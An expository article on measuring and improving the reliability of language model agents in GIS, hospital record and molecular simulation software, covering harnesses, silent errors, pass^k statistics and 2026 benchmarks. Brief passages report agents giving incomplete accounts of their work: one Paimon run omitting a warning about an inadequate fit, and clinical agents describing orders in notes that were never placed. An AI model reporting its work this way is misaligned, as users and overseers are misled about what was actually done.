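# Making language model agents dependable in specialised professional software

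## How a language model agent operates professional software

A language model agent is a program that carries out a task in a loop. A language model chooses an action, other software performs it, and the model receives the result and chooses the next action. Since about 2023, researchers have built agents that operate software made for trained specialists, such as the mapping systems of city planners, the record systems of hospitals and the simulation programs of engineers. People can use these agents to request, in plain language, work that used to require a specialist, but the agents often return results that look right and are wrong.

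### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model continues a passage of text, one small piece at a time. It cannot open a file or run a program itself. The software around the model, called the harness, does this for it. The harness gives the model tools, selects the text it receives, and sets its permissions and checks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and defines the harness as everything except the model. The smallest harness it reports has about 100 lines of code, and the largest reach a million.

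Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, offers a stricter definition with four conditions, and argues for each by taking it away. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without an interface to tools, it cannot touch anything outside its own text. Someone also has to manage the context, meaning the text that the model receives at each step, because the record of old steps otherwise crowds out the useful information. The last condition is at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions; without it, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports having done. (Confusingly, "harness" also names the program that runs a finished agent through a set of test tasks. That program wraps an agent, where an agent's own harness wraps a model.)

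The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, for example the function "buffer" with the layer "schools" and the distance "500 metres". The model only writes the request, and the harness runs the function. The functions may do anything from clicking the mouse to running arbitrary code to performing one fixed professional operation.

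Suppose a city planner types "Find the land within 500 m of every open school." The harness adds standing instructions and a description of each tool, then sends the combined text to the model. The model responds with a tool call, perhaps one that lists the map layers in the project. The harness runs the function and appends the list to the text. The model then receives everything so far and produces the next call, which opens the schools layer. Further calls draw a circle, called a buffer, around each school, merge overlapping circles and compute the area. When the model produces ordinary prose instead of a tool call, the harness delivers it to the planner as the answer, along with the finished map file.

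*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 100 test tasks for agents in hospital records, describes the same loop formally. At turn t, the agent chooses a tool call aₜ based on the instruction I and its earlier observations o₁ to oₜ₋₁. The software then moves from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ) and returns a new observation oₜ. The state changes when a call writes data, such as a new prescription, but not when it only reads data, such as in a search for laboratory results. The loop ends when the agent gives a final response or reaches a step limit.

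Two features of this set-up greatly affect reliability. The agent never sees the whole state, only the answers to its queries, so it does not account for facts it has not looked up. Every action also passes through ordinary program code before it takes effect, so a developer can add a check there.

### Three kinds of professional software

A geographic information system (GIS) stores, analyses and maps data tied to places on Earth. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency, for instance, uses a GIS to work out flood hazard zones from data on terrain, rivers and land parcels, and the national flood insurance programme relies on the resulting maps.

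A clinical record system stores a hospital's patient information, including diagnoses, laboratory results, notes and prescriptions. Agents usually access it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organisation HL7 for exchanging health information electronically. FHIR divides a record into units called resources, such as one observation or one medication request.

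An engineering simulator takes a description of a physical system's parts and the conditions it is under, and computes how the system will behave. LAMMPS, which is widely used in materials science, does molecular dynamics, which means it calculates the motion of the atoms in a material over a long series of very short time steps.

All three are harder for an agent than sending email or filling in a calendar, and much of the difficulty comes from unwritten conventions that practitioners know but requests leave out. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 349 test tasks built from questions that working analysts had posted on a public forum. GIS experts marked each task with the traps it contains, sometimes several. Mismatched coordinate systems appear in 244 tasks and silently spoil every distance and area computed afterwards. Ambiguous boundaries appear in 180; for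 example, a request for features inside a district may leave unclear whether a feature that touches the border counts. Unit mismatches appear in 47.

Simulators have a similar problem with boundary conditions, which set what happens at the edge of the simulated region. Molecular dynamics often uses a periodic box, where an atom that leaves through one face comes back in through the opposite one. A program can save that atom's position "wrapped", back inside the box, or "unwrapped", as though it had kept going. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a mismatch between packages that its system of agents, Paimon, has to resolve. An analysis program that reads wrapped positions as unwrapped ones will treat a small step across the face of the box as a jump across its whole width, even though the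 numbers in the file are correct.

The work also takes many dependent steps. The reference solutions of Pothuri and colleagues take 11.7 tool calls on average and up to 43, and the clinical tasks of Liu and colleagues take 27 on average. Each step uses the output of an earlier one, so an early mistake affects everything after it, even if the later steps are themselves done correctly. Park and colleagues observe that a workflow's success rate is the product of its stages' success rates, each measured only on the runs that reached that stage. Good results on short tasks are therefore weak evidence of reliability on long ones. If each of 27 calls had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, and no mistakes were corrected, only about 58% of runs would succeed.

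The results of specialised work are also hard to judge without training. Most people notice when an email has gone to the wrong colleague, but few can tell that a diffusion coefficient is off by half. One of the clinical skills that Liu and colleagues test is noticing that two estimates of kidney function, based on different substances in the blood, disagree. Both the GIS and the simulation researchers hope that agents will open specialised work to people without the training, but those people are the least able to see that an answer is wrong.

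### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park and colleagues sort their agents' errors by how much damage they do and how easy they are to detect. A benign error departs from the instructions but leaves the result valid. A loud error is obvious because it produces a crash, a refusal or an absurd result. With a silent error, the run completes and the result is plausible but wrong.

The clearest example involves a single setting, the time step in a molecular dynamics simulation, measured in femtoseconds (1 fs is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). The user asks for 2 fs.

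| Time step the agent sets | What happens | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fs | The simulation needs twice as many steps; the physics stays valid | Benign |
| 3 fs | The run completes, but its thermodynamics are corrupt | Silent |
| 10 fs | The simulation crashes at once | Loud |

The kinds have no sharp boundaries between them, as Park and colleagues say, and the most dangerous value in the table is a fairly small error. The much larger error of 10 fs makes the run fail, so it leaves no finished result that anyone could mistake for a good one.

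A wrong temperature is a slightly different case. If an agent sets 3000 K where the user asked for 300 K, the run may well finish, and Park and colleagues count the error as loud because the results are obviously unphysical. A materials scientist would see this immediately, but a newcomer might paste the results into a report, so whether such an error is loud depends partly on who reads the output.

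How graders classify an error can also depend on what the agent tells the user. In one Paimon test, the written procedure called for a longer simulation whenever a measure of fit fell below 0.97. In four runs the fit was slightly below that, and the agent reported its result anyway. In three of those reports the agent said that the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer run, so the human graders called the error benign. In the fourth it left out the warning, and they called the error silent.

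Park and colleagues write that only inspecting the simulation script can catch a silent error, because the output shows no sign of it. That seems a little too strong, since an independent calculation of the same quantity could expose one too. But they are right to worry that nothing prompts the user to check. The same instruction can also lead to a flawless run one time and a silent error the next, so one good result is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. In 30 complete runs of one Paimon workflow, every error that spoiled the result was silent.

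### Removed, reduced and contained

Some protections remove these errors by leaving the agent no way to make them. Others reduce how often the agent makes them, or contain them by catching them or limiting their effect.

A developer could give the agent a simulation function that has no time-step argument and always uses a value suited to the material. This removes the risk of the agent choosing a wrong time step if the function is its only route to the simulator, but not if it can also write its own scripts. A sentence in the agent's instructions about suitable time steps reduces the error, by an amount that only testing can establish. A program that reads each finished script and returns any with a step above 2 fs contains the error. The agent can still write 3 fs, but the simulator never receives the script.

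When a developer removes a setting and fixes its value, that choice applies to every user. If the value is wrong for some material, every run with that material will use the wrong value.

### The running example: land near schools

A simple job like the planner's request can contain two different kinds of silent error. The city lies at latitude 60°, about as far north as Oslo or Helsinki, and the planner wants the land within 500 m of every open school.

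Fault A is a geometric error. The agent finds the schools in a layer that uses Web Mercator, the projection behind most online street maps, and draws the buffers in that map's units. A projection is a rule for flattening the globe, and Mercator draws every circle of latitude as long as the equator. The real circle at latitude φ is only cos φ times as long, so the map stretches east–west distances by 1/cos φ. It stretches north–south distances equally to preserve small shapes. At 60°, cos φ is one half, so the map doubles distances and a buffer of 500 map units reaches only 250 m on the ground. Each circle therefore covers a quarter of the right area (π × 0.25² ≈ 0.196 km² instead of π × 0.5² ≈ 0.785 km²) and wrongly excludes a family 400 m from a school.

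The software gives no error message because it is working as documented. According to *How Buffer (Analysis) works*, a page of Esri's documentation for the commercial GIS ArcGIS, the default method measures distance on the flat map if the layer has a projected coordinate system. If the layer holds plain latitudes and longitudes and the user gives the distance in metres, the same default measures along the curved Earth. An identical tool call can therefore be right on one file and wrong on another. Web Mercator is a projected system whose unit is the metre, so "500 metres" looks like a valid argument. It is also the default for a new map in ArcGIS Pro, so it is easy to end up using it. The stretch is easy to notice over long distances. In an example from Esri's *Geodesic versus planar distance*, Reykjavik to Moscow measures 6,890 km on the flat map, but the true distance is 3,310 km. The stretch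 is harder to notice in a buffer around a school, which still looks like a circle.

Fault B is a factual error. The agent uses a layer that includes closed schools and draws a buffer around each of them. It may not have read a column that gives each school's status, or it may have picked an old file over a newer one. Every geometric operation can still be correct, and a circle around a closed school is a valid shape, so the software does not reject it.

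In a city with 40 open schools and 10 closed ones, far enough apart that no circles overlap, the right answer is 31.4 km². Fault A alone gives 7.9 km², and Fault B alone gives 39.3 km². Someone who does not know the city could believe any of these figures. If the agent makes Fault A and also measures the area in map units, each circle comes out at 0.785 km² and the total at the correct 31.4 km², but the map shows only a quarter of the land it should. A planner who had worked out the expected total by hand would find that it matched.

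A program can detect Fault A from the layer's coordinate system and the city's latitude. To detect Fault B, a program needs data on which schools are open. If the city keeps its list of closures outside the layer, even a program that reads every column of the layer will miss the fault.

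## Measuring whether an agent can be relied on

Most tests of agents report an average success rate, the share of attempts that a grader accepts. Two mapping agents could both score 90% and be very different to work with. One might always fail on the same tenth of its tasks, such as those with a layer in Web Mercator, and a planning department could learn not to give it those tasks. The other might fail on a random tenth of its attempts at any task, so its users could not predict which maps would be wrong. An average also counts a misnamed file the same as a deleted database.

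### At least once, or every time

To tell the two agents apart, a tester has to run each task more than once. Two measures summarise the repeated runs: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, independently each time, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ. A high pass@k is enough for a programmer with a good test suite, who can use the tests to find the attempt that worked. Pass^k matters more to a planner who cannot see a silent error, because she can't tell which attempts succeeded.

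Nobody knows p, so testers run the task n times, count c successes and estimate both quantities from the count. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula subtracts from 1 the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. The second gives the share that contain only successes. If nine of ten runs succeed and k = 4, there are 210 possible groups. With only one failed run, no group can contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1.0. The failed run is absent from 126 of the groups, so pass^4 is 126/210 = 0.6.

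Computing 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 is simpler than counting, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this happens because raising a noisy number to a power exaggerates upward errors more than downward ones. The counting formula has no such bias, but its estimates are still rough. With p set to 0.9, the paper's variance formula gives the estimate of 0.6 a standard error of about 0.28.

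The mix of tasks matters too. All the agents in this table succeed on 90% of attempts.

| Success probability across tasks | Mean | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A tester therefore has to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall mean of 0.9 to the eighth power gives 0.43 for all three agents, which is correct only for the first.

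Milletarì and Kundu give a case where the choice of measure changes the conclusion. Further training on business tasks clearly raised the average success rate of Qwen-3.8-27b, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost vanished at pass@20. This suggests that the training mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already do occasionally, an improvement in reliability that pass@20 does not measure. In the banking scenario, the average rose from 0.479 to 0.624, but the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Someone whose work resembled those 28 tasks might have preferred the old version.

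### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any q that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest failure rate the tester can't rule out is therefore q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

At 95% confidence, 300 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below 1%. Ten clean runs show that it is below 26%, and three, a common number in published tests, show that it is below 63%. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, so a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean runs and a rate below 0.01% about 30,000. If even one run fails, more runs are needed.

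A guarantee by construction rules out an error through the design of the agent's tools. If an agent can draw buffers only with a function that always measures along the curved Earth, it cannot make Fault A, which is drawing the buffer in stretched map units. A programmer can establish this by reading and testing the function, without running the agent. The guarantee covers only that error. The agent can still draw correct circles around closed schools, and only testing the agent can measure how often it does.

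The 3/n rule also assumes that the test runs resemble the real work and that the tester would recognise a failure. Web Mercator hardly stretches Singapore, which is close to the equator, so 300 clean runs on maps of Singapore could not rule out Fault A in Oslo. If every school in the test data is open, no number of runs will reveal Fault B.

Repeating a few tasks many times is a weaker test than it looks. Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty about an agent's average on a wider population of tasks. With m tasks and n runs of each, the variance of the measured average is

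(τ² + w/n) / m

where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks and w is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the average was 0.4825. Treating the 400 outcomes as 400 separate pieces of evidence gave a standard error of 0.025, but the correct calculation gave 0.073, almost three times as much. The simulated tasks had success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so τ² was 1/12, and even unlimited runs of 20 such tasks would leave an expected standard error of about 0.065. The remedy is more tasks, and they have to be a fair sample of the work.

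The difference between two agents on the same tasks can be measured more precisely than either agent's average, because the difficulty of the tasks largely cancels out. In the banking scenario, each average had a standard error of at least 0.03, but the gain of 0.145 between them had a standard error of only 0.012.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

People expect more of a reliable colleague than repeated success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) surveys how aviation, nuclear power, rail signalling and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, and identifies four recurring concerns. Consistency means runs under identical conditions turn out alike. Robustness means performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety, defined narrowly,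 means the harm stays limited when the agent fails. The paper measures these with twelve metrics, each scaled from 0 to 1, with higher values better.

| Dimension | Metric | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Action mix | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
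| Consistency | Action order | Number of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | Variation between runs in cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected tool failures, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with renamed fields and changed data formats |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
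| Predictability | Calibration | Gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | Mean squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | Seriousness of the worst violation in tasks that contain one |

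The outcome metric is strict. An agent that approves the same refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04 on that task, and one that approves it in four scores 0.36. An agent scores 1 if all five runs agree, even if they all fail, so the metric means little unless accuracy is reported with it. Using only five runs also slightly inflates a poor agent's score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, but would score 0 with unlimited runs.

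Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every map and is right about 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which maps to check. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination, and Rabanser and colleagues use it alone to represent predictability. Their overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and otherwise causes a catastrophe would still get a good average.

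They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, files and code, and they used the 165 in its validation set. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent serves customers by changing bookings and issuing refunds in a database. They used only 26 of these 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times, with random sampling switched off where the provider allowed it. Further runs used reworded instructions, changed data formats or simulated tool failures. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model checked the record of the run for broken rules.

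Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and narrow choices make consistent behaviour easier, though they allow that its difficulty or the test protocol could explain the difference. If they are right, an agent should behave more consistently in a clinical or mapping system with a small set of well-defined functions than on the open web.

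The dimensions moved at different speeds:

- Outcome consistency stayed low, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version with 14 models, put the scores between 30% and 75%. The published paper credits readers with finding a mistake in an earlier preprint's calculation of this metric, so that range may have shifted.
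- Most models coped with tool failures and changed formats. Rewording the request hurt some of them much more, especially on GAIA.
- Newer models state their overall chance of success more accurately. Telling good runs from bad ones is another matter: this has not noticeably improved on GAIA, and on τ-bench most models' confidence was no better than chance for deciding which answers to keep.
- Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

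Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The authors think a model with more ways to solve a problem varies more in which one it uses.

When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, the agents' predictability scores rose almost everywhere. An agent that solves a task and confidently says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Grading errors can therefore make an agent look less reliable than it is, while a grader that misses silent errors will make it look more reliable.

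### When tools fail

The near-perfect scores for handling tool failures are somewhat suspect. The Princeton test introduces a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the testing software itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries, so only about 2% of calls would return a failure to the agent.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under much more pressure. Its benchmark contains 300 tasks, and 14 models attempted 199 of them three times each. (The other 101 need vision, which some of the models lack.) Even without injected faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved 82.9% of the 199 tasks at least once (pass@3), but Sonnet solved 67.8% in all three attempts (pass^3) and Gemini only 57.8%.

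The researchers then tested three models on 161 tasks involving ordinary office services, making each call to a service fail with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Each failure was a "too many requests" error, a server error or a delay of two to four seconds. As the failure rate rose, pass@3 changed little, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, but its pass^3 still fell from about 71% to 56.5%.

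Ye and colleagues conclude that faults damage consistency far more than peak capability. Part of this difference comes from how the measures are calculated. If an agent's chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.75 on every task, pass@3 falls only from 0.999 to 0.984, while pass^3 falls from 0.73 to 0.42. Any drop in the success rate that stays above 0.5 produces this pattern. The scoring also widens the gap, since recovery from faults makes up a fifth of each run's score and a run needs 0.75 to pass. A run that did 90% of the work but recovered from no fault would score 0.72 and fail. The experiment does show that a test reporting only pass@3 would have missed a serious loss of reliability. It is weaker evidence that consistency is a separate ability that faults damage.

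*Claw-Eval* also compared its graders with a language model judging alone. Its graders combine fixed program checks with a language model and use logs kept by the simulated services. The language model judging alone had the full transcript and the grading code, but it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined method caught. Giving it the logs did not help. Rabanser and colleagues rely on a language model to judge safety, which they list as a limitation, so the low violation rates they report may be somewhat too low.

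### Does the agent do the same thing twice?

Success rates don't show how an agent reached its results. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and compared the 1,140 records. The tools were simulated and always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model.

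The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The arguments varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69. Argument overlap was lower on deliberately ambiguous tasks (0.52) than on the others (0.72). When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps. The final written answers almost never matched word for word, even when the tool calls did.

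Yagubyan then checked which kind of variation was associated with failure. Model and task combinations with a stable order of tools succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those with an unstable order. The stability of the tools' arguments was not significantly related to success. He concludes that differences in arguments are benign, and that developers can use a stable tool order as a sign of reliability that doesn't require an answer key.

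That conclusion probably holds for address books, where "Alice" and "alice" find the same person, but it is a poor guide to professional software, where a single wrong argument often produces a wrong result without an error message. Using a time step of 3 fs instead of 2 fs does not change the order of tools, and neither does Fault A, where only the buffer distance is wrong. An agent that made this mistake in every run would get a perfect score for tool order. The tasks were also short, averaging about three calls even at the hardest level, so the order had little room to vary.

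### Objections and replies

Reliability needs its own measures because two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. Some people doubt this, because an agent that is always right is automatically consistent and can safely report full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, but respond that no current agent is near that level on realistic work. In their post, they estimate that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure, so an agent might reach that accuracy long before testing could prove it.

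They also concede that progress in reliability need not be slow just because it is slower than progress in accuracy. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They do not expect the trend to stay linear, because they think the step from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. This is a reasonable guess, but their data do not test it.

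Another complaint is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that can try several routes may get around obstacles better. The reply is that users should drop or reweight the metrics that do not suit their work. A harder problem for professional software is that an agent can be consistently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues argue that failures which always fall on the same tasks are easier to find and guard against, but this is true only once somebody has noticed them. When an error is silent, a user who gets the same wrong map five times may well trust it more than if the agent had produced it once.

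The Princeton results come from only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and other harnesses could give different profiles. Switching off random sampling may also make the agents look steadier than they are in use.

Reliability engineers could object to how the word "reliability" is used for agents, because in their field it means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Estimating that probability requires a definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and a known range of conditions. Rabanser and colleagues reply that general-purpose agents have none of these yet, and they present their metrics as a working substitute until they do. Agents with narrow jobs have less need of the substitute. A planning department that uses an agent only to draw buffers from its own map layers knows roughly which requests will come and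 which data they will use. It could estimate a failure rate in the engineers' sense if it had a way to tell a wrong map from a right one.

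## How agents perform in GIS, clinical and engineering software

Researchers need correct answers to measure how often an agent is wrong, and producing those answers for professional software takes expert work. They have now done this for several kinds of software. On two benchmarks published in 2026, the best models tested completed about a third of the GIS tasks and just under half of the clinical tasks. Newer models may well do better.

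### Maps and spatial data

Pothuri and colleagues built GISAgentBench from forum questions and moved each question to new data so that an agent cannot recall a published answer. In one task, the agent must create a 400 m buffer around every census tract in New York and calculate the percentage of the buffered area that is parkland. The agent can use 128 ready-made functions but cannot write its own code. Every task can be solved with those functions alone, so a missing tool cannot explain a wrong result.

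A program grades the output file by checking its coordinate system, geometry type and required columns, then comparing its values with the reference answer. It accepts differences of up to 0.01%, plus an absolute allowance of 10⁻⁶ that matters only for values near zero. If one value is outside the tolerance, the agent fails the whole task. This would catch Fault A, the buffer in stretched map units, but it may also reject work that a planner would accept. GIS software draws a circle as a polygon, which covers 1.6% less area than the true circle if it has 20 sides and 0.4% less if it has 40. If a task doesn't specify the number of sides, an agent that picks a different number from the reference solution will fail.

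The researchers ran six models once on each task in July 2026, with a limit of 50 tool calls. The closeness score in the table gives partial credit for matching rows, values and shapes.

| Model | Tasks solved | Closeness (0 to 1) | Tool calls that returned an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7% | 0.66 | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5% | 0.61 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 27.5% | 0.60 | 4.3% |
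| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 0.54 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8% | 0.44 | 12.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3% | 0.38 | 9.5% |

Each success rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The last column matters more for reliability. Fewer than 3% of Gemini's tool calls returned an error, yet it failed two thirds of its tasks, so most of what went wrong produced no error message.

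Pothuri and colleagues sorted 1,381 failed runs by cause, allowing several causes per run. The agent left out a necessary operation in 28.3% of the runs. In 18.4%, it did the right operations in the wrong order, most often by computing slopes from an elevation grid before changing the grid's resolution. It used the wrong tool in 13.4%, typically a plain spatial join where the task needed one that also adds up values. It used wrong parameters or formulas in only 7.8%. Pothuri and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly at planning.

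The share of failures attributed to wrong parameters is probably too low. In another 14.1% of the failed runs, the agent did every required operation in a valid order but still got a wrong result, for reasons that can't be seen from the tool names. Fault A could easily fall into this group, because the agent calls the buffer function at the right point and gets only the distance wrong.

The six models failed more often on tasks where experts had marked traps in advance. Together, they solved 15.2% of the tasks with invalid or overlapping shapes and 22.0% of those with mismatched coordinate systems, compared with about 28% of the tasks without the trap in each case. The marked tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

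In the paper's results, agents get shapes right more often than complete tables of values, but the test for shapes is lenient. A polygon counts as found if its overlap with the reference polygon is at least half the area the two cover together. At New York's latitude, about 41° north, Fault A would produce circles with 57% of the right area, and all would count as found. The strict success rate does not have this weakness.

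The answer key needed checking too. Claude Fable 5, a frontier model that the researchers kept out of the test, wrote the reference solutions. It had better access than the agents, since it could read the data directly and run its own Python code. Three GIS experts among the paper's authors then traced every solution by hand and found the same kind of silent error that the agents had made. The automatic checks had passed these mistakes, which included slopes computed on elevation data whose coordinates were in degrees.

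Some faulty tasks may remain. The researchers labelled 190 failed runs as cases where every model failed the same task in the same way, which they think suggests a fault in the task rather than the agent. Those runs would correspond to about 32 tasks, and dropping all of them would raise Gemini's score only to about 36%.

### Hospital records

Liu and colleagues adapted the 100 tasks in PhysicianBench from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a specialist uses the patient's record to answer a primary care doctor's question. A task may require the agent to review a patient's history, judge whether her treatment is adequate, place orders and write a management plan. An older benchmark, MedAgentBench, mostly tests single steps such as placing one order.

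Each run gets its own copy of HAPI FHIR, an open-source record server, loaded with one patient's record. The researchers removed identifying details and slightly altered the values. The agent has nine functions for searching the record, four for creating orders, appointments and messages, and one for writing files. The agent writes to a working server, so the graders can check whether an order exists instead of relying on the agent's own report.

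The tasks contain 670 checkpoints in total, which the researchers grade in three ways:

- A program queries the server, for example to check that a prescription has the right drug, dose and frequency.
- For results such as a stroke risk score, a program computes the right value from the record, a language model finds the agent's value in its written note, and the program compares the two.
- A language model alone grades clinical reasoning and documentation against a written rubric.

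An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and the average task has 6.7. An agent with an independent 89% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete about 46% of tasks.

The best model, GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026), completed 46.3% on average over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 31.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 with 29.3% and GPT-5.4 with 27.7%. The best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%. GPT-5.5 completed 28 of the 100 tasks in all three runs, and the published scores imply that it completed 62 at least once. (The paper gives 57.4% for at least one success. That figure fits the other scores only if the researchers calculated it from each task's success rate instead of counting tasks.)

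Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest score in GIS, completed 6.0% of the clinical tasks and came second to last among the 12 models. The two tests used different harnesses and settings, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a high GIS score is a poor reason to choose a model for hospital records.

Liu and colleagues think GPT-5.5 did better partly because it searched the record more thoroughly. It averaged 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Opus 4.6. More searching is not enough on its own, since Kimi-K2.6 also averaged 42 and completed only 17% of tasks.

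On average across the models, half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning. Orders and other actions accounted for 19%, documentation for 18% and data retrieval for 12%. These shares partly depend on how many checkpoints of each kind the benchmark contains, so reasoning isn't necessarily the agents' weakest skill.

In a closer comparison, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. Their usual error was to leave something out, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When they failed to carry out an action, it was mostly because they had described the right order in the written note but never created it on the server. This error is easy to miss, because a doctor who reads "urgent cardiology referral" in a plan will probably assume that the referral exists.

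Opus 4.6 made several of these errors in one run. The patient, a 69-year-old woman, had secondary adrenal insufficiency, meaning that her adrenal glands made too little cortisol because of faulty signals from her pituitary gland. Her body still made aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt. The agent found a high level of the hormone renin and diagnosed primary adrenal insufficiency (Addison's disease), in which the adrenal glands themselves fail. The same laboratory results included an aldosterone level of 37 ng/dL, which fits poorly with that diagnosis because Addison's disease usually lowers aldosterone.

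The agent then recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone. The patient did not need it, and it can raise blood pressure, which was already high. The plan also mentioned an urgent cardiology referral that the agent never ordered. The plan was well organised and cited real test results, so a reader would have had to know endocrinology to see the medication error.

The grading is most trustworthy where a program checks the server. Grading by rubric is more open to doubt. Each rubric began with one specialist's answer, and other specialists might treat the patient differently. Eleven physicians, most of them in general internal medicine, reviewed the tasks and rubrics, but a language model applies the rubrics to each run. As in the tests by Ye and colleagues, a language model judging alone could pass an unsafe plan. It could also fail a good plan for its unexpected wording.

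### Simulations of atoms

Paimon, the system of agents built by Park and colleagues, computes how quickly lithium ions move through a battery's liquid electrolyte. GPT-5 plans the work and passes each part to an agent that specialises in one simulation or analysis program. Of 30 complete runs, 22 had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent errors. With so few runs, the true rate of silent errors could be between about 5% and 30%.

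The researchers also gave the same instructions and tools to a single GPT-5 agent, which produced 12 silent errors and one loud error in 30 runs. They warn that a better-designed single agent might do as well as Paimon.

A complete run takes about 12 hours on a graphics processor, so Park and colleagues used precomputed simulation results for larger tests. They split the work into five stages and checked the agent's output after each. A run that passed a check received the precomputed results and moved to the next stage. The basic version of Paimon passed all five stages in 29.7% of 300 runs. Adding a shared data format, a committee of models that reviews each step, and records of earlier successful runs raised this to 74.7%. Letting the models reason for longer raised it to 90.0% in a smaller test of 100 runs.

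Many of the basic version's failures happened when one agent used another's output. In one case, an agent misread a log file from the previous simulation and chose the wrong moment as the starting point for the next one, which then ran normally.

In a separate test, an agent using GPT-5-mini wrote LAMMPS scripts to measure how far lithium ions move over time. This measurement has to exclude any drift of the whole liquid. The agent used the "com" option, which subtracts the average motion of the selected atoms. But it had selected only the lithium ions, so the option removed part of the movement the script was supposed to measure. The agent made this mistake in 99 of 100 scripts, so comparing repeated attempts would have shown almost perfect agreement despite the error.

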